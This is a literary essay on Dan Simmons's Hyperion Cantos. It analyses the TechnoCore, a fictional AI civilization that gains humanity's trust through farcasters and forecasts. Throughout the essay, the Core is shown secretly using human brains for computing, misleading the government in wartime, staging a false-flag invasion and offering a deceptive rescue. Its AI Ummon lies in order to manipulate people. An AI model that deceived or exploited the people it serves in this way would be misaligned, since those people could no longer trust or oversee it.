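# Dan Simmons's Hyperion and the TechnoCore as a fictional picture of AI betrayal

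## Who was Dan Simmons, and what is the TechnoCore?

The Hyperion Cantos is a series of four science fiction novels by the American writer Dan Simmons (1948–2026): *Hyperion* (1989), *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997). The story opens in the far future, when humans live on some two hundred worlds. They get their fastest transport, most of their advanced technology and much of their political advice from the TechnoCore, or Core. The Core is a civilization of artificial intelligences that broke away from human control centuries earlier but remained an ally. Over the first two novels, the human characters discover that it has been exploiting them all along. The Core is a fictional example of a danger that AI researchers now discuss seriously, in which a capable system wins trust by being useful while pursuing other aims. Simmons developed the idea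 in the late 1980s for a space adventure that draws heavily on the poetry of John Keats, and it is best understood as part of that story.

### A schoolteacher's story

Simmons grew up in the Midwest, earned an English degree at Wabash College in Indiana and a master's at Washington University in St. Louis, and taught elementary school from about 1971 to 1987. In a 2001 interview with White, *A Conversation With Dan Simmons*, he said he spent his last four years in the job creating and teaching advanced classes for fourth to sixth graders.

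Simmons wrote in the evenings, at weekends and in the summers, and by the spring of 1981 he had nearly given up. He recalled in Nightmare Magazine's *Dan Simmons* that three magazines had accepted his stories and then closed before they could pay him, and that his wife was pregnant. He went to a week-long writers' workshop in Colorado as a farewell to writing. One of the teachers was Harlan Ellison, a well-known science fiction writer and a ferocious critic. Just before turning to Simmons's story, Ellison told a man who had written sixty-four novels that he would never be a writer. Ellison liked Simmons's story, told him that he was a writer whether or not he ever wrote anything again, and asked to enter it in a *Twilight Zone Magazine* contest for unpublished authors. The story, "The River Styx Runs Upstream", tied for first place among more than fifteen thousand entries and was published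 in 1982.

Simmons first made his name in horror. *Song of Kali* (1985), set in Calcutta, won the World Fantasy Award. In 1989 he published three books in three genres: a mainstream novel, *Phases of Gravity*; an enormous horror novel, *Carrion Comfort*; and *Hyperion*, which won the Hugo Award, the best-known prize in science fiction. *Carrion Comfort* has some bearing on the Core, because its villains are a hidden group of people who can control other people's minds and who feed on the suffering they inflict. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry, *Simmons, Dan*, compares it with *Hyperion*, whose heroes also find that they have been playing by the rules of somebody else's game. Simmons was evidently thinking about secret manipulators in both books, though the manipulators are computers only in *Hyperion*.

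*Hyperion*, *The Fall of Hyperion* and *The Rise of Endymion* each won a Locus Award, and *The Fall of Hyperion* also won the British Science Fiction Association Award. Simmons later wrote thrillers, historical novels such as *The Terror* (2007) and a second far-future epic, *Ilium* and *Olympos*. He published little in his last decade and died in Longmont, Colorado, on 21 February 2026.

Simmons began inventing the Hyperion universe before his writing career started. He told White that he first imagined the Shrike, the monster at the centre of the books, in the winter of 1971, while writing an epic poem for fun. The following year he put it into a long fantasy tale for his fourth-graders in Washington, Missouri. Some years later he told the tale again to sixth-graders in Colorado, half an hour a day for 182 days, and the Shrike gripped them most. The first published story from this universe,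 "Remembering Siri", appeared in a magazine in 1983, and Simmons later made it one of the tales in *Hyperion*. The push to write the novels came when he and his wife wanted to buy an old house, and his agent thought that two science fiction novels would bring the $25,000 advance they needed for the down payment. He wrote both in eighteen months.

The four volumes tell two stories. *Hyperion* and *The Fall of Hyperion* are one, and the two Endymion books, which begin 274 years later, are the other. "I don't write duologies", Simmons said to Silver (2003), in *Dan Simmons*; he wrote very long novels, and modern publishing split them. He also corrected himself as he went. In Locus' *Dan Simmons* (1997), he admitted that some things in *Hyperion* "were not as first perceived", and he promised more revision of that kind in the final book. A character's beliefs about the Core in the first volume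 therefore show what that character knew at the time, and may not hold three books later.

### The world as *Hyperion* opens

A black hole swallowed Old Earth in an event that people remember as the Big Mistake, and the survivors scattered to other star systems. Most of their descendants now live under the Hegemony, an interstellar government with a strong element of direct democracy, in which citizens take part through an electronic assembly called the All Thing. Its leader, Meina Gladstone, is chief executive of the Senate.

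Farcasters hold the Hegemony together. They are portals that let a person step instantly from one planet to another. The worlds that have them form the WorldWeb, where the distance between stars hardly matters to the inhabitants. Elsewhere, people must travel by starship. Humans invented the ships' main drive, but the farcasters come from the Core, as does the fatline, which sends messages faster than light.

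In *Flesh, Steel and Uncertain Words*, a thesis on the altered humans of the first two novels, Otero i Besolí (2024) argues that the Hegemony has come to rely on the Core's advice and predictions in all matters. Its citizens also depend on the comlogs they carry, which connect them to the public network and serve as their identification. One character compares being on a planet where hers cannot connect to being blind and deaf.

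The Ousters are humans who left the Web for deep space, altered their bodies to live there and refused the Core's technology. The Hegemony regards them as barbarians. When the first novel begins, war with them is about to reach the planet Hyperion, a colony that has no farcaster link to the Web. The Shrike, a four-armed killer made of blades and thorns, lives there near the Time Tombs, huge structures that travel backwards through time. It can manipulate time, and a religious cult worships it. The cult sends seven pilgrims to the Tombs. On the way, they agree to tell one another why they have come, a structure modelled on Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*. Six of them do so before the book ends, and the seventh disappears before his turn.

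In *Hyperion*, the reader learns about the Core mostly from these tales, whose tellers have partial knowledge and private reasons for sharing it.

### Secession and the three factions

Humans created the Core, and at first it served them. Ahonen (2022), in *Tietoisuuden virtausta kvasihavainnoituvissa Gibson-matriiseissa*, a Finnish master's thesis on the AIs of *Hyperion*, observes that Simmons reveals their history in small pieces throughout the book. One of the larger pieces comes from the poet Martin Silenus, who was asleep on a long space voyage when the Core left human service. He woke to find that it had "offered its help as an ally rather than a slave". Another passage, quoted in Shmoop's study guide *The TechnoCore*, describes the break as peaceful and dates it to more than three centuries before the story.

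The AIs stopped obeying humans without staging an uprising, and they kept supplying machines and advice as an independent power. Treaties govern some of the relations between the two. One treaty limits the Core to a handful of cybrids, which are human bodies that it grows and that an AI personality inhabits. The Core also has an official political role through the AI Advisory Council, whose advice human leaders are free to reject. During the fighting over the planet Bressia, for example, the council and the billions of voices in the All Thing wanted to pull out, but Gladstone and about a dozen other senators kept the war going. Humans still formally make the decisions, but they cannot inspect or command the Core, and they know little about its aims. When the detective Brawne Lamia asks a hacker friend, a professional who has worked with computer systems since childhood, what the AIs' own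 projects are, he answers that no one knows and passes on a rumour about the evolution of consciousness.

Lamia gets a better answer from her client Johnny, a cybrid whose personality the Core modelled on John Keats. After the two of them break into the Core's data, he tells her that the Core has three parties.

In Ahonen's paraphrase, the Stables believe in some form of symbiosis with humanity, while the Volatiles see humanity as a threat and recommend its destruction. The Ultimates fall between the two. In lines Ahonen quotes directly, they "have been obsessed with the UI Project" for five centuries. The project is an attempt to build an Ultimate Intelligence, a mind with the powers of a god, and the Ultimates care about human survival only as far as it affects that project. Ahonen concludes that opinion inside the Core ranges from ignoring humanity to killing it. That seems slightly unfair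 to the Stables, though at this stage nobody has told Lamia what their symbiosis involves.

If the Ultimates have been at work for five centuries and the AIs seceded a little over three centuries ago, the project began while the AIs still officially served humans.

Reference works disagree about the TechnoCore's factions. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* lists two, one that thinks the universe needs disorder and another that thinks it needs order. That is wrong for at least the first novel, in which Johnny names three factions and sorts them by what they want for humanity and for the Ultimate Intelligence, without mentioning order or chaos. Webb (2019), in *The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons*, also lists three and matches Johnny on the Stables and Volatiles, but describes the Ultimates as ready to make way for a negotiated new order. Johnny says nothing to suggest negotiation. Webb is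 summarizing two novels, and the phrase may owe more to the second. Shmoop's joking version, in which the Ultimates don't care about humans either way and only want to know everything, is closer to *Hyperion* itself.

The Core has factions, so Ahonen's description of it as many separate AIs fits better than Otero i Besolí's term, "hivemind". In Ahonen's account, each AI is a subject in its own right, and they form alliances, work against one another and on one occasion commit what looks very much like murder. The victim was Johnny, which is why he needed a detective. Ahonen compares the Core to the cyberspace minds of William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and to the AIs of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which also hold the real power over a rich human society. Unlike Banks's AIs, the Core works almost entirely out of human sight.

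All the factions are concerned with Hyperion. According to Shmoop's guide, the Core can predict 98.9995 percent of human events up to two centuries ahead, but events on Hyperion are among those it cannot predict. Johnny tells Lamia that an interstellar war is certain and that the Core's forecasts are clear about the disruption of the Web, but that what happens on Hyperion itself is "problematic". According to Ahonen, the Core is the main opponent of bringing the planet into the farcaster network. Hyperion is the one place the Core cannot forecast, which is a serious matter for minds that rely on forecasting everything. This explains why a backward colony that is home to a monster has become central to everyone's plans.

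### Keats, artificial life and prophecy

Simmons said less about AI than the Core's large role in his novels might suggest. His fullest statement came in August 1997, as the last novel appeared, in BookPage's interview *Dan Simmons* (1997). Asked whether the futures he had imagined for religion and technology were a sort of prophecy, he replied, "No, I don't believe in prophecy", and described the books as a story, a development of ideas. He said that artificial life intrigued him more than intelligence alone, and he described a new life form that evolves inside our networks and enters into "living relation with humanity". He did not say that this relation must go badly. His plainest warning in the interview, made while talking about churches, was that human beings are almost always corrupted by the control they wield over others.

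When the writer Philip Purser-Hallard asked him about such matters on another occasion, Simmons named Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* as the best discussion of our relationship to our autonomous creations. The book studies machines, economies and societies as things that grow and evolve like organisms. Simmons had acknowledged it at the front of *The Rise of Endymion*, but it came out in 1994, so it can have shaped only the two later novels, not the Core as it appeared in 1989. Neither remark amounts to a position on how governments or companies should handle real AI, and the novels alone don't justify attributing one to him.

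The older source is Keats, whose unfinished long poems *Hyperion* and *The Fall of Hyperion* gave Simmons his titles. Both poems deal with the Titans, the old gods of Greek myth, after the younger Olympians have overthrown them. In the first, the sea god Oceanus advises his fellow Titans to accept their defeat. He argues that they once displaced older powers themselves, and that the Olympians are their own offspring and finer than they are. Simmons told BookPage that he valued this idea of succession, in which older gods must yield to the newer ones that evolve after them, and that it was where his interest in artificial life met the poem.

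If humans are the Titans and the AIs are their children, the Titans' story already contains most of the situation in *Hyperion*. The parallel is imperfect in useful ways. Oceanus can recommend surrender because the new gods surpass the old in beauty as well as strength, but little that the Core does in these books would have persuaded him. The Core is also in the Titans' position. It is trying to build an intelligence far greater than its own members, who have to ask, as humans do, what happens to the makers once it exists.

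## How does the TechnoCore deceive humanity, and how is it stopped?

*The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) alternates between the pilgrims at the Time Tombs and Gladstone's government. The narrator is Joseph Severn, a second cybrid modelled on Keats. He sees the pilgrims in his dreams, so Gladstone keeps him close, officially as a court artist. By the end, he and Gladstone know that the Core has made humanity dependent on it, secretly exploited the people it serves, misled their government in wartime, attacked them in disguise and then offered to rescue them.

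### Machines that nobody could check

The dependence goes back to the loss of Old Earth, which most citizens believe was an accident. In the first novel, the Consul, a Hegemony diplomat and one of the pilgrims, tells the others that it was deliberate. *Liminal Monster and the Conflict Between Human and Machine* (Auramo, 2013) quotes his account, in which parts of the Core and their human partners in the young Hegemony planned the planet's death and worked out the exodus decades in advance. The survivors ended up light-years apart, which gave them a use for instant travel.

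By Gladstone's time, people have built their lives around the farcasters. Auramo cites the poet Martin Silenus's former house, where portals connect thirty-eight rooms on thirty-six worlds, including a bathroom on an open raft in an alien ocean. Few people board a starship if a portal will take them. Kara.Reviews' *Review of The Fall of Hyperion* adds that the Core has suppressed any radical new technology that might upset this arrangement. Ummon, an AI who explains much of the plot to Brawne Lamia, compares the Core's products to the goods that white settlers gave to Native Americans, calling them "beads and trinkets of devices you could neither build nor understand".

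Palmer (1999) observes in *Galactic Empires and the Contemporary Extravaganza* that the Core had looked like a perfectly obedient servant that never broke down. Centuries of good service were strong evidence that a portal would deliver a traveller to the right planet, but not about what else happened on the way, and nobody in the Hegemony understood a portal well enough to find out. Officials could likewise compare the Core's forecasts with what happened afterwards but could not follow the reasoning behind them, so a forecaster with an excellent record could still mislead them once, when it mattered most.

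The Core also uses people's neurons for part of its computing, without their knowledge or consent. It lives inside the farcaster network, in the gap between one portal and the next. In Krekeler's scene-by-scene summary of the novel, it draws on people's minds while they are passing through. In SuperSummary's *The Fall of Hyperion*, it reaches them through the datasphere, the public information network that citizens consult all day. Palmer points out the irony that the Hegemony's citizens believed machines had taken over all the work, when they had been working for the machines.

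This need for human brains helps to explain why the Core served humanity so well for so long, even though one of its factions wanted humanity dead. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews thought after *Hyperion* that the AIs considered people irrelevant, but learned from the sequel that people were essential to the Core's plans, at least in the short term. Humanity is in danger once the Core decides that it can get its computing from far fewer people.

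### Councillor Albedo and the false Ousters

The Core's representative in Gladstone's government is Councillor Albedo, who attends meetings as a projection. In an early chapter, he is present while ministers, generals and senators discuss the fleet that is leaving to defend Hyperion from the Ousters, and nobody finds this odd. Afterwards, Gladstone tells Severn that it would be folly to admit him to the councils of government "if it were possible to keep secrets from the Core". Apparently she has long assumed that the Core hears everything.

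At that meeting, Severn calls the war stupid. He argues that the Hegemony has not fought a real war in the seven centuries since its founding and has little idea what the Ousters can do. Leigh Hunt, Gladstone's closest aide, answers that the government has already weighed these points. Polls in the All Thing show 98 percent approval for the war.

The Ouster force at Hyperion then turns out to be much stronger than predicted. An admiral asks for two hundred more ships, which will put two thirds of the Hegemony's fleet in one remote system, and Gladstone agrees after hearing that the fighting will be over within a week. Soon afterwards, invaders attack a dozen points in the Web itself. The Core could bring about the humans' decision to send the ships without giving orders, because the government relied on its predictions. It only had to leave the commanders and Gladstone with the wrong picture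 of the enemy.

Albedo also uses ridicule to keep secrets. When Severn asks him at a state dinner about a rumour that the Core has built a replica of Old Earth, Albedo responds with jokes at Severn's expense. Severn later dies on Old Earth, or on a world that looks exactly like it.

The invaders bombard the planet Heaven's Gate and burn God's Grove, the home of the Templars, a religious order devoted to trees. The Templars' leader had believed the Ousters had promised to spare his world. The Core had built the invaders' ships, grown their crews, and sent them against the Web disguised as Ousters, whom everyone already feared. The disguise worked partly because real Ousters were attacking Hyperion at the same time, and partly because hardly anyone in the Web had ever met one.

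The Ousters were also a convenient enemy because, in the Consul's account, they were the only human society the Core did not dominate and were next on the Hegemony's list for extermination. If the Hegemony believed the Ousters were burning its planets, it might destroy them on the Core's behalf.

### The offer of rescue

Albedo then offers a giant deathwand, a larger version of a weapon that soldiers carry by hand, which the Core can supply to kill every Ouster in range. It would kill everyone else in range too, and SuperSummary puts that range at three light-years. The Core therefore proposes moving billions of citizens into the labyrinths, vast ancient tunnels beneath nine planets, where they would be safe. Gladstone, who is losing planets by the hour, is interested.

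The tunnels are a trap. The Shrike leads Father Paul Duré, a Jesuit, through a labyrinth packed with human corpses for as far as he can see, and he doesn't know why they are there. Gladstone later works out the reason and tells her commanders that the Core's hostile factions mean to keep "a few million slaves penned underground" and use their brains for whatever computing the Core still needs. Krekeler adds that cruciforms would keep the prisoners alive. These cross-shaped parasites bring their carriers back from the dead with damaged minds.

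Albedo had spoken of sheltering billions, but a few million survivors would be fewer than one in ten thousand of the Hegemony's hundred and thirty billion citizens. The government would have done most of the killing itself, with a weapon it had accepted for its own defence, and the people who obeyed the order to take shelter would have become captives.

Severn hears Duré's story and sets out with Hunt to warn Gladstone. They step into a farcaster that should take them to Government House but come out on Old Earth, where the Core holds them. Because the government relies on the Core for transport, the Core can easily intercept its messengers.

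### Three messages

Gladstone learns the truth from three messages, and each tells her something different.

One piece of evidence comes from Admiral William Ajunta Lee. Before the invaders destroy his task force near the ocean planet Mare Infinitus, he reports that the bodies of captured "Ousters" destroy themselves, just as cybrids do. Only the Core makes cybrids, so Gladstone can conclude that the Core made at least some of the invaders. She cannot tell from a few bodies whether it made all of them, or which of the AIs gave the order.

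Gladstone has asked the Consul to negotiate with the Ousters at Hyperion, although he has betrayed both sides in the past. The Ousters put him on trial for killing four of their people. They also tell him that they attacked only Hyperion, and that their other fleets are where the Hegemony had always believed them to be. Theo Lane, the governor-general of Hyperion, is with him and reports this to Gladstone. The denial is more believable than one from the accused, relayed by a confessed double agent's companion, would normally be, because the Ousters admit to attacking Hyperion and because Lee reached a matching conclusion in another star system without having spoken to them.

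Gladstone now knows who the enemy is but has no way to hit back. According to Krekeler, she takes General Morpurgo, one of her senior commanders, to an uninhabited planet to show him both messages. Her plan is still only to set off the deathwand where it will hurt nobody, and she wants to sleep before settling the details.

Severn reaches Gladstone in a dream. He is dying of tuberculosis in a copy of the rooms in Rome where Keats died, and in his last hours his mind has entered the Core's information space, where the AI Ummon has told him that the Core lives inside the farcaster network. This is the most useful of the three messages, because it gives Gladstone a target, but it is also the hardest to check. She has some reason to trust Severn's dreams, since his earlier ones about the pilgrims matched the reports that reached the government by fatline. But those dreams showed him events on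 Hyperion, while here he is repeating what an AI told him.

Gladstone had asked Albedo where the Core kept its hardware, but none of the decisive evidence came through him. Lee's people had the bodies, and the Consul's party met the Ousters in person. The evidence was still not fully independent of the Core, which had created Severn and supplied the fatline that carried Lane's report. Ummon was also a Core AI, though he was at odds with the factions behind the attack. Gladstone's main advantage was that she had several witnesses who could not have agreed on a story beforehand, one of whom the hostile AIs had tried to silence.

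### Gladstone's choice

Ummon's faction had earlier told Gladstone that humanity could choose between certain extermination and a terrible war with an uncertain result. She chose the war. Krekeler describes her visiting world after world on the eve of the invasion, knowing that she was about to betray their people and believing that this would save the species. Kara.Reviews calls her complicit in the fall and says she had a long plan of her own but failed to see how far the Core's betrayal went. She had expected a war with the Ousters, but the Core had staged most of it.

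Gladstone's final plan is to destroy the farcaster network with the Core inside it. The network's more than seventy-three million portals depend on 263 containment spheres, each holding a singularity, and she orders her forces to destroy all the spheres at once. Morpurgo will take a warship carrying the deathwand into a farcaster and set the weapon off between portals, where the Core lives. When the invasion began, Lee had proposed blowing up the spheres in nine threatened systems to slow the enemy, and the war council had reluctantly agreed. Gladstone extends that tactic to every world in the Web.

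Gladstone shares the plan with Morpurgo and Admiral Singh on another remote planet, where she hopes the Core cannot listen. Singh draws a pistol and tells her she is mad, and Morpurgo kills him. Singh's reaction is not foolish, since he has just heard his head of government propose to wreck her own civilization because of a dream. Gladstone regrets having so little evidence, and Morpurgo replies, "Sometimes, dreams are all that separate us from the machines."

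There is little time to look for more, because the Core's device is due to go off at Hyperion within hours, as a demonstration to the Ousters, and the invaders are still burning planets. A public warning would give families a chance to get home, but it would also alert the Core to the plan. Gladstone therefore explains the plan to her citizens in a broadcast moments before the portals close, without holding a vote, even though the Hegemony prides itself on direct democracy.

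A rough calculation supports Gladstone's decision. Suppose closing the network would kill a billion people, far more than the millions of deaths that Krekeler and SuperSummary mention. If she is right about the Core, waiting will kill nearly all of the hundred and thirty billion. Counting lives alone, and assuming the plan works, she should act if the chance that she is right is greater than one in a hundred and thirty, and her evidence made it much higher than that.

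Much the same calculation would have supported Albedo, since his weapon would also have saved far more people than it killed if his story had been true. When whole civilizations are at stake, almost any threat seems to justify drastic action, so the decision has to rest on which story has better support. Gladstone had three sources that fitted together, while Albedo's story came only from the Core.

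### What it cost

The plan appears to work. The invading ships stop, and the people who board them find nobody inside. This is the best proof in the book that the Core was behind the invasion, and Gladstone could not have had it before she acted. Morpurgo and those with him die with the deathwand. Krekeler notes that nobody ever learned what the explosion did. Webb writes that the TechnoCore is destroyed, but it survives in the later novels.

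Some people die or lose limbs when a portal closes while they are halfway through it. SuperSummary counts millions of deaths in transit, while Krekeler puts those in the thousands and says that millions died in homes that had no other way in or out. Hundreds of thousands go mad when the datasphere disappears. The Hegemony's warships are weeks or months from anywhere, and because of time dilation, years will pass at home before they arrive. Auramo quotes the passage in which a parent who went to work on another planet, expecting to be home that evening, will now be delayed by eleven years. In the grandest houses, family members in different rooms are suddenly light-years apart.

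Palmer misremembers this part of the story when he writes that the portals broke down because the Core, which maintained them, had turned on its human masters. A human, Gladstone, decided to close them, and she therefore has to answer for the people who died. The mistake matters because Palmer's essay argues that Simmons's characters have adventures but no power to make political choices, and Gladstone is the obvious exception.

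*VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (8)* (Chachra, 2024) compares the closing of the farcasters with the halt in air travel in 2020, which left Chachra unable to see the people closest to her for fifteen months except on a screen. She is just as interested in the harm the network did while it was running. The islanders of the ocean planet Maui-Covenant rebelled to keep the farcasters out and lost, and tourists and industry then ruined the planet. For people on worlds like that one, the end of the Web might have been a relief, though it came much too late.

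Kara.Reviews goes further in Gladstone's defence and describes the Hegemony as a destructive empire, run by a rich few, that readers are not supposed to mourn. The reviewer accepts technology, and even dependence on it, and objects only when people give up their freedom in exchange. But the reviewer also laments that the collapse throws billions of innocent citizens into chaos. Gladstone believes that it will all work out for the best, and the reviewer answers that "we can never be sure". Neither Chachra nor Kara.Reviews calls her decision wrong. Words Deferred's *The Fall of Hyperion* finds the ending a satisfactory resolution to the story and does not discuss whether Gladstone was right.

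Gladstone's conduct before the last day is harder to defend than her decision to close the network. On that day, the Core was listening to every council and an attack was already under way, so she had no obvious way to close it gently. But she had known for much longer that the Core was dangerous, and in that time the Hegemony made no preparations for life without it. Stockpiles or extra starships would have saved lives whatever happened, although any serious effort to provide them might also have alerted the Core.

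On Tau Ceti Center, the capital, a crowd of millions gathers and looks for someone to blame. Gladstone walks out to them alone, and they kill her.

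## What do the AI characters and the Endymion books change?

Johnny and Joseph Severn, both made by the Core, and the AI Ummon complicate the picture of the Core as an enemy, because each helps humans understand it. Lamia would not have heard of the Core's three factions without Johnny, and Gladstone would not have known where to strike without Severn. The two Endymion novels then show that some of what humans learned from Ummon was false.

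### Two copies of Keats

One of the Core's projects is to rebuild the personalities of dead people, and Shmoop names Ezra Pound and John Keats among them. The result is a cybrid, whose body is genetically human but whose mind runs in the Core.

Johnny, the first Keats cybrid, hires Lamia to investigate his own murder. An attacker had briefly shut down his AI mind, and he lost some of his memory. Lamia follows the trail to other AIs and to the planet Hyperion, and she and Johnny fall in love. He then cuts his connection to the Core and moves his mind into the brain of his cybrid body, which makes him mortal. Killers soon shoot him. Lamia saves his personality in a storage device implanted in her head and sets out for Hyperion, carrying the device and his unborn child.

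The second is Severn, who takes his name from the painter who nursed the real Keats in Rome. Gladstone's aide Leigh Hunt has the same name as the editor who first published Keats's poems. When the Core traps the two men on Old Earth, Hunt ends up nursing Severn. The Shrike stands outside the house and won't let Hunt leave until Severn is dead.

Both cybrids remember Keats's life, but they cannot both be Keats, and they soon have little else in common. Johnny becomes a lover and a fugitive, while Severn sits in war councils and sketches the Hegemony's leaders. Ahonen calls Johnny an approximation of the poet, which seems about right for either of them, but this doesn't settle whether an approximation of one person can be a person in his own right.

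### Is a cybrid a person?

Most people in the Hegemony would rather not have cybrids around. Early on, Hunt asks Severn why, and Severn answers, in a passage Auramo quotes, that it is "the Frankenstein monster syndrome", the fear of anything that looks human but isn't completely human. He supposes this was also the real reason for outlawing androids, the manufactured workers of an earlier age.

Ahonen opens his thesis with the Google employee who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become conscious. Its output had included talk of sadness and worry about being switched off. Experts rejected the claim, and Ahonen attributes part of the public's interest in such stories to a human habit of reading human qualities into unfamiliar things. Lamia could be making the same mistake with Johnny. He is charming and talks like a poet, but the Core is very good at producing agreeable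 company, including the well-mannered Albedo.

Johnny's and Severn's actions are more persuasive evidence of their sincerity than how they talk. Johnny gives up a mind that might have lasted for centuries for one human lifetime, and he lives very little of it. Severn spends his last hours getting Gladstone a warning that leads her to attack his makers. A patient enough deceiver might have arranged even this, but people judge one another's sincerity on much weaker evidence.

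The cybrids' bodies also matter. Ahonen describes Johnny as an advanced robot in human form, and Auramo says that cybrids are essentially androids. Neither description suggests that Johnny could father a child or that Severn could die of tuberculosis. Having human bodies doesn't prove that they have feelings, but it does mean that they have something to lose, unlike Albedo's projection.

Auramo places the cybrids between colonizer and colonized, at home with neither. Hegemony citizens distrust them, and other AIs are willing to kill them. Their position also makes them useful interpreters, as when Johnny takes Lamia to meet Ummon.

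### Ummon's lesson

The Shrike attacks Lamia at the Time Tombs, and while unconscious she finds herself in the Core's information space with Johnny's stored personality. There they meet an AI named Ummon, after the Japanese name for the Chinese Zen master Yunmen. The AI teaches through koans, short, baffling exchanges that Zen masters use to push a pupil out of ordinary reasoning. Simmons prints Ummon's speech in square brackets, with slashes instead of commas. Lamia can follow only part of it, and Johnny explains the rest.

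Ummon says openly that the Core trapped humanity with its gifts, and he believes the arrangement damaged the AIs too. In a passage Auramo quotes, he compares them to a slave owner on his plantation and concludes that "we lost ourselves". The Volatiles want to end the symbiosis by "cutting out the parasite", meaning humankind.

He then describes a war between two gods. In the far future the Core has built its Ultimate Intelligence, but finds that a second one has evolved out of human consciousness. The two fight across time. Part of the human one, called Empathy, does not want to fight and has fled into the past. This gives the Keats project a much stranger purpose than literary research, because Ummon's faction hoped that a cybrid, half human and half AI, might be a suitable body for Empathy.

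After the lesson, Ummon kills Johnny and lets Lamia go. Until then, Ummon has been the most helpful AI in the book. He has confessed to crimes he could easily have hidden, which tends to make the rest of what he says more believable. The killing suggests that his candour had little to do with goodwill, though neither Lamia nor a first-time reader has much reason yet to doubt the facts he gave her.

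### The Core joins the Church

*Endymion* (1996) begins nearly three centuries after the farcasters fell. The Catholic Church was a small relic under the Hegemony, but the cruciform has given it power over most human worlds, which it rules through the Pax, its civil and military arm.

In the first two novels, centuries of damaging resurrections by the cruciform had left the members of one tribe on Hyperion sexless and feeble-minded. In the Endymion books, the Church offers a version that restores people intact and claims the improvement as its own work, though it came from the Core. In *Blest Be the Void That Binds*, a review of *The Rise of Endymion* for Christianity Today, Susan Wise Bauer writes that the Church purchased the technology. The word fits because the Church's leaders know they are dealing with the Core. Albedo returns as the Core's envoy, this time to the Vatican.

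The Core also gives the Pax a new starship drive that crosses any distance almost at once but kills everyone on board. Passengers with cruciforms come back to life on arrival. Father-Captain Federico de Soya, the priest and naval officer whom the Pax sends to hunt Aenea, dies again and again as he searches different star systems. A citizen who refuses the cruciform therefore gives up fast travel as well as resurrection.

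According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling devices, the cruciform makes its wearers dependent on the Pax, gives their minds over to the Core and doubles as a shock collar. The Core computes with the wearers' brains, as it once did with the brains of travellers, and murders people when it needs more capacity.

| | Farcasters | Cruciforms |
|---|---|---|
| What people get | Instant travel between worlds | Resurrection, and the use of ships that kill their passengers |
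| How the Core reaches their brains | Through the portals and the datasphere | Through a parasite that they carry all the time |
| Who knows about the Core's part | Everyone knows who runs the portals, but hardly anyone knows about the computing | A few Church leaders know who supplies the cruciform, and most believers do not |
| What keeps people in | Their homes, jobs and families are on different worlds | Fear of death, and pain if the Core chooses to inflict it |
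| How it ends | Gladstone destroys the whole network in a day | Individuals give up the cruciform, and then a general revolt brings down the Pax |

The second bargain is harder to refuse. A person could live decently on a world without farcasters, as the colonists of Maui-Covenant wanted to do, but turning down the cruciform means accepting a death that the neighbours will escape. Raul Endymion, the hunting guide from Hyperion who narrates both books, turns it down. The Church's leaders have less excuse than Gladstone's ministers, whose ally was deceiving them, because the cardinals hide the ally from their own followers. Still, Publishers Weekly's review of *The Rise of Endymion* notes that the Church's revival has more significance than its leaders realize.

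### Eighty instructions

In the last novel, Aenea traces the Core's ancestry to Tierra, a real experiment by the biologist Thomas Ray at the University of Delaware. This ancestry explains why the Core keeps returning to human brains. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) described his attempt to start evolution inside a computer.

Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. He put a single copy into a memory that could hold 60,000 instructions. The system ran each program in short turns on the processor and occasionally flipped a bit, the smallest unit of data, which made some copies faulty.

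Without deaths, the memory would have filled up and everything would have stopped. Ray therefore added a "reaper", which began deleting programs once the memory was about 80 percent full. The first run of copies reached that point at about 375 programs. The reaper took programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom, and errors moved a program up, so the reaper usually deleted old or defective ones. Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that without it "there wouldn't be any room for anyone else to be born".

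Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray traced one of them to a single flipped bit. The original program marked the start of its copying routine with one pattern and its own end with another. The flipped bit turned the first pattern into the second, so the program measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. The shortened offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra protected each program's memory only against writing, so other programs could read and run it. The 45-instruction program searched nearby memory for the missing routine and ran a neighbour's copy.

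The parasite did not directly harm its host, but it was smaller and competed with it for space. Some programs of 79 instructions then resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evaded this resistance. Later, programs that Ray called hyper-parasites appeared. When a parasite used their copying routine, they kept control instead of handing it back and made the parasite copy them, which wiped the parasites out. Some programs that could reproduce only in groups then evolved among the closely related programs that remained, and cheats soon invaded the groups.

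Ray's parasite fits the Core quite well, but in only one respect. It lacks a copying routine and runs its neighbour's, much as the Core lacks computing power of its own and runs on its customers' brains. But the parasite, a 45-instruction program, arose by accident and had no plans, whereas the Core conceals what it is doing and thinks centuries ahead. Ray also ran his programs on a simulated computer so that they could not get out. To the real machine they were only data, and he thought them no more dangerous than the text in a word processor. For Aenea's history to hold, their descendants must have escaped into the wider network.

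The origin is certainly an afterthought, because Ray published in 1991, after both Hyperion novels had come out. Simmons probably found Tierra in Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, which discusses Ray's work.

### What Ummon got wrong

In Aenea's history, which traces the Core back to Tierra, the Core has been a parasite from the start. This reverses the Volatiles' view, reported by Ummon, that humankind was the parasite. EBSCO's article on the first two novels takes the older view that the AIs evolved in symbiosis with humanity and then decided they no longer needed it, which was a fair summary of the story as of 1990.

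The later books also undermine Ummon's account of the Ultimate Intelligence. TV Tropes points out that he presented the Core's god as the greatest of all designed minds, in a universe where someone has to program and build such minds. The later books show AIs evolving by competition and predation, much as animals do, and reveal that Ummon was lying much of the time to manipulate Lamia and Johnny. In the story, the lies lasted because Martin Silenus turned the events of the first two novels into a famous epic poem, which repeats what Ummon said.

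Gladstone targeted the farcaster network because of the claim that the Core lived inside it. Even that claim was incomplete at best, since the Core survived the network's destruction, although the invasion stopped.

The Endymion books also reveal that an unknown power moved Old Earth to safety in the Magellanic Cloud, where Aenea grows up, so the Core neither destroyed the planet nor took it. The Shrike, which killed people in the first two novels, now protects her from the Core's assassins.

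### Aenea

Aenea is the daughter of Lamia and Johnny. At twelve she walks into the Time Tombs and comes out in the age of the Pax, which teaches that she is an abomination. Kirkus Reviews listed Raul's instructions with some amusement: he has to protect her, find Earth, defeat the Core, befriend the Ousters and, "oh, yes", topple the Church.

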